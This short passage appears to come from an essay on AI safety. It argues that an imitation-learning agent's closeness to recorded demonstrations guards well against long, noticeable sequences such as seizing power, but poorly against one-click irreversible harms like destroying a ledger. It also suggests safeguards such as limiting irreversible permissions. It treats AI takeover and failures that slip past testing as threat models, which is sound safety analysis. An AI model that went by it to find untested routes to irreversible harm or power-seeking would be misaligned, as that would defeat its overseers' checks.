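The guarantee is also stronger for disasters that require many unusual steps. Seizing power would take a long series of actions, each unlike anything in the records, with many chances for someone to notice. Destroying a ledger can take one click on a screen that clerks use every day. An imitator could very reliably avoid the first kind of disaster and still cause the second at a rate that testers couldn't detect with any affordable set of recordings.

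Closeness still gives some evidence about failures that nobody thought to test for. That evidence is most useful when the company compares whole runs, limits the agent's permission to take irreversible actions, and separately counts the failures it can identify.
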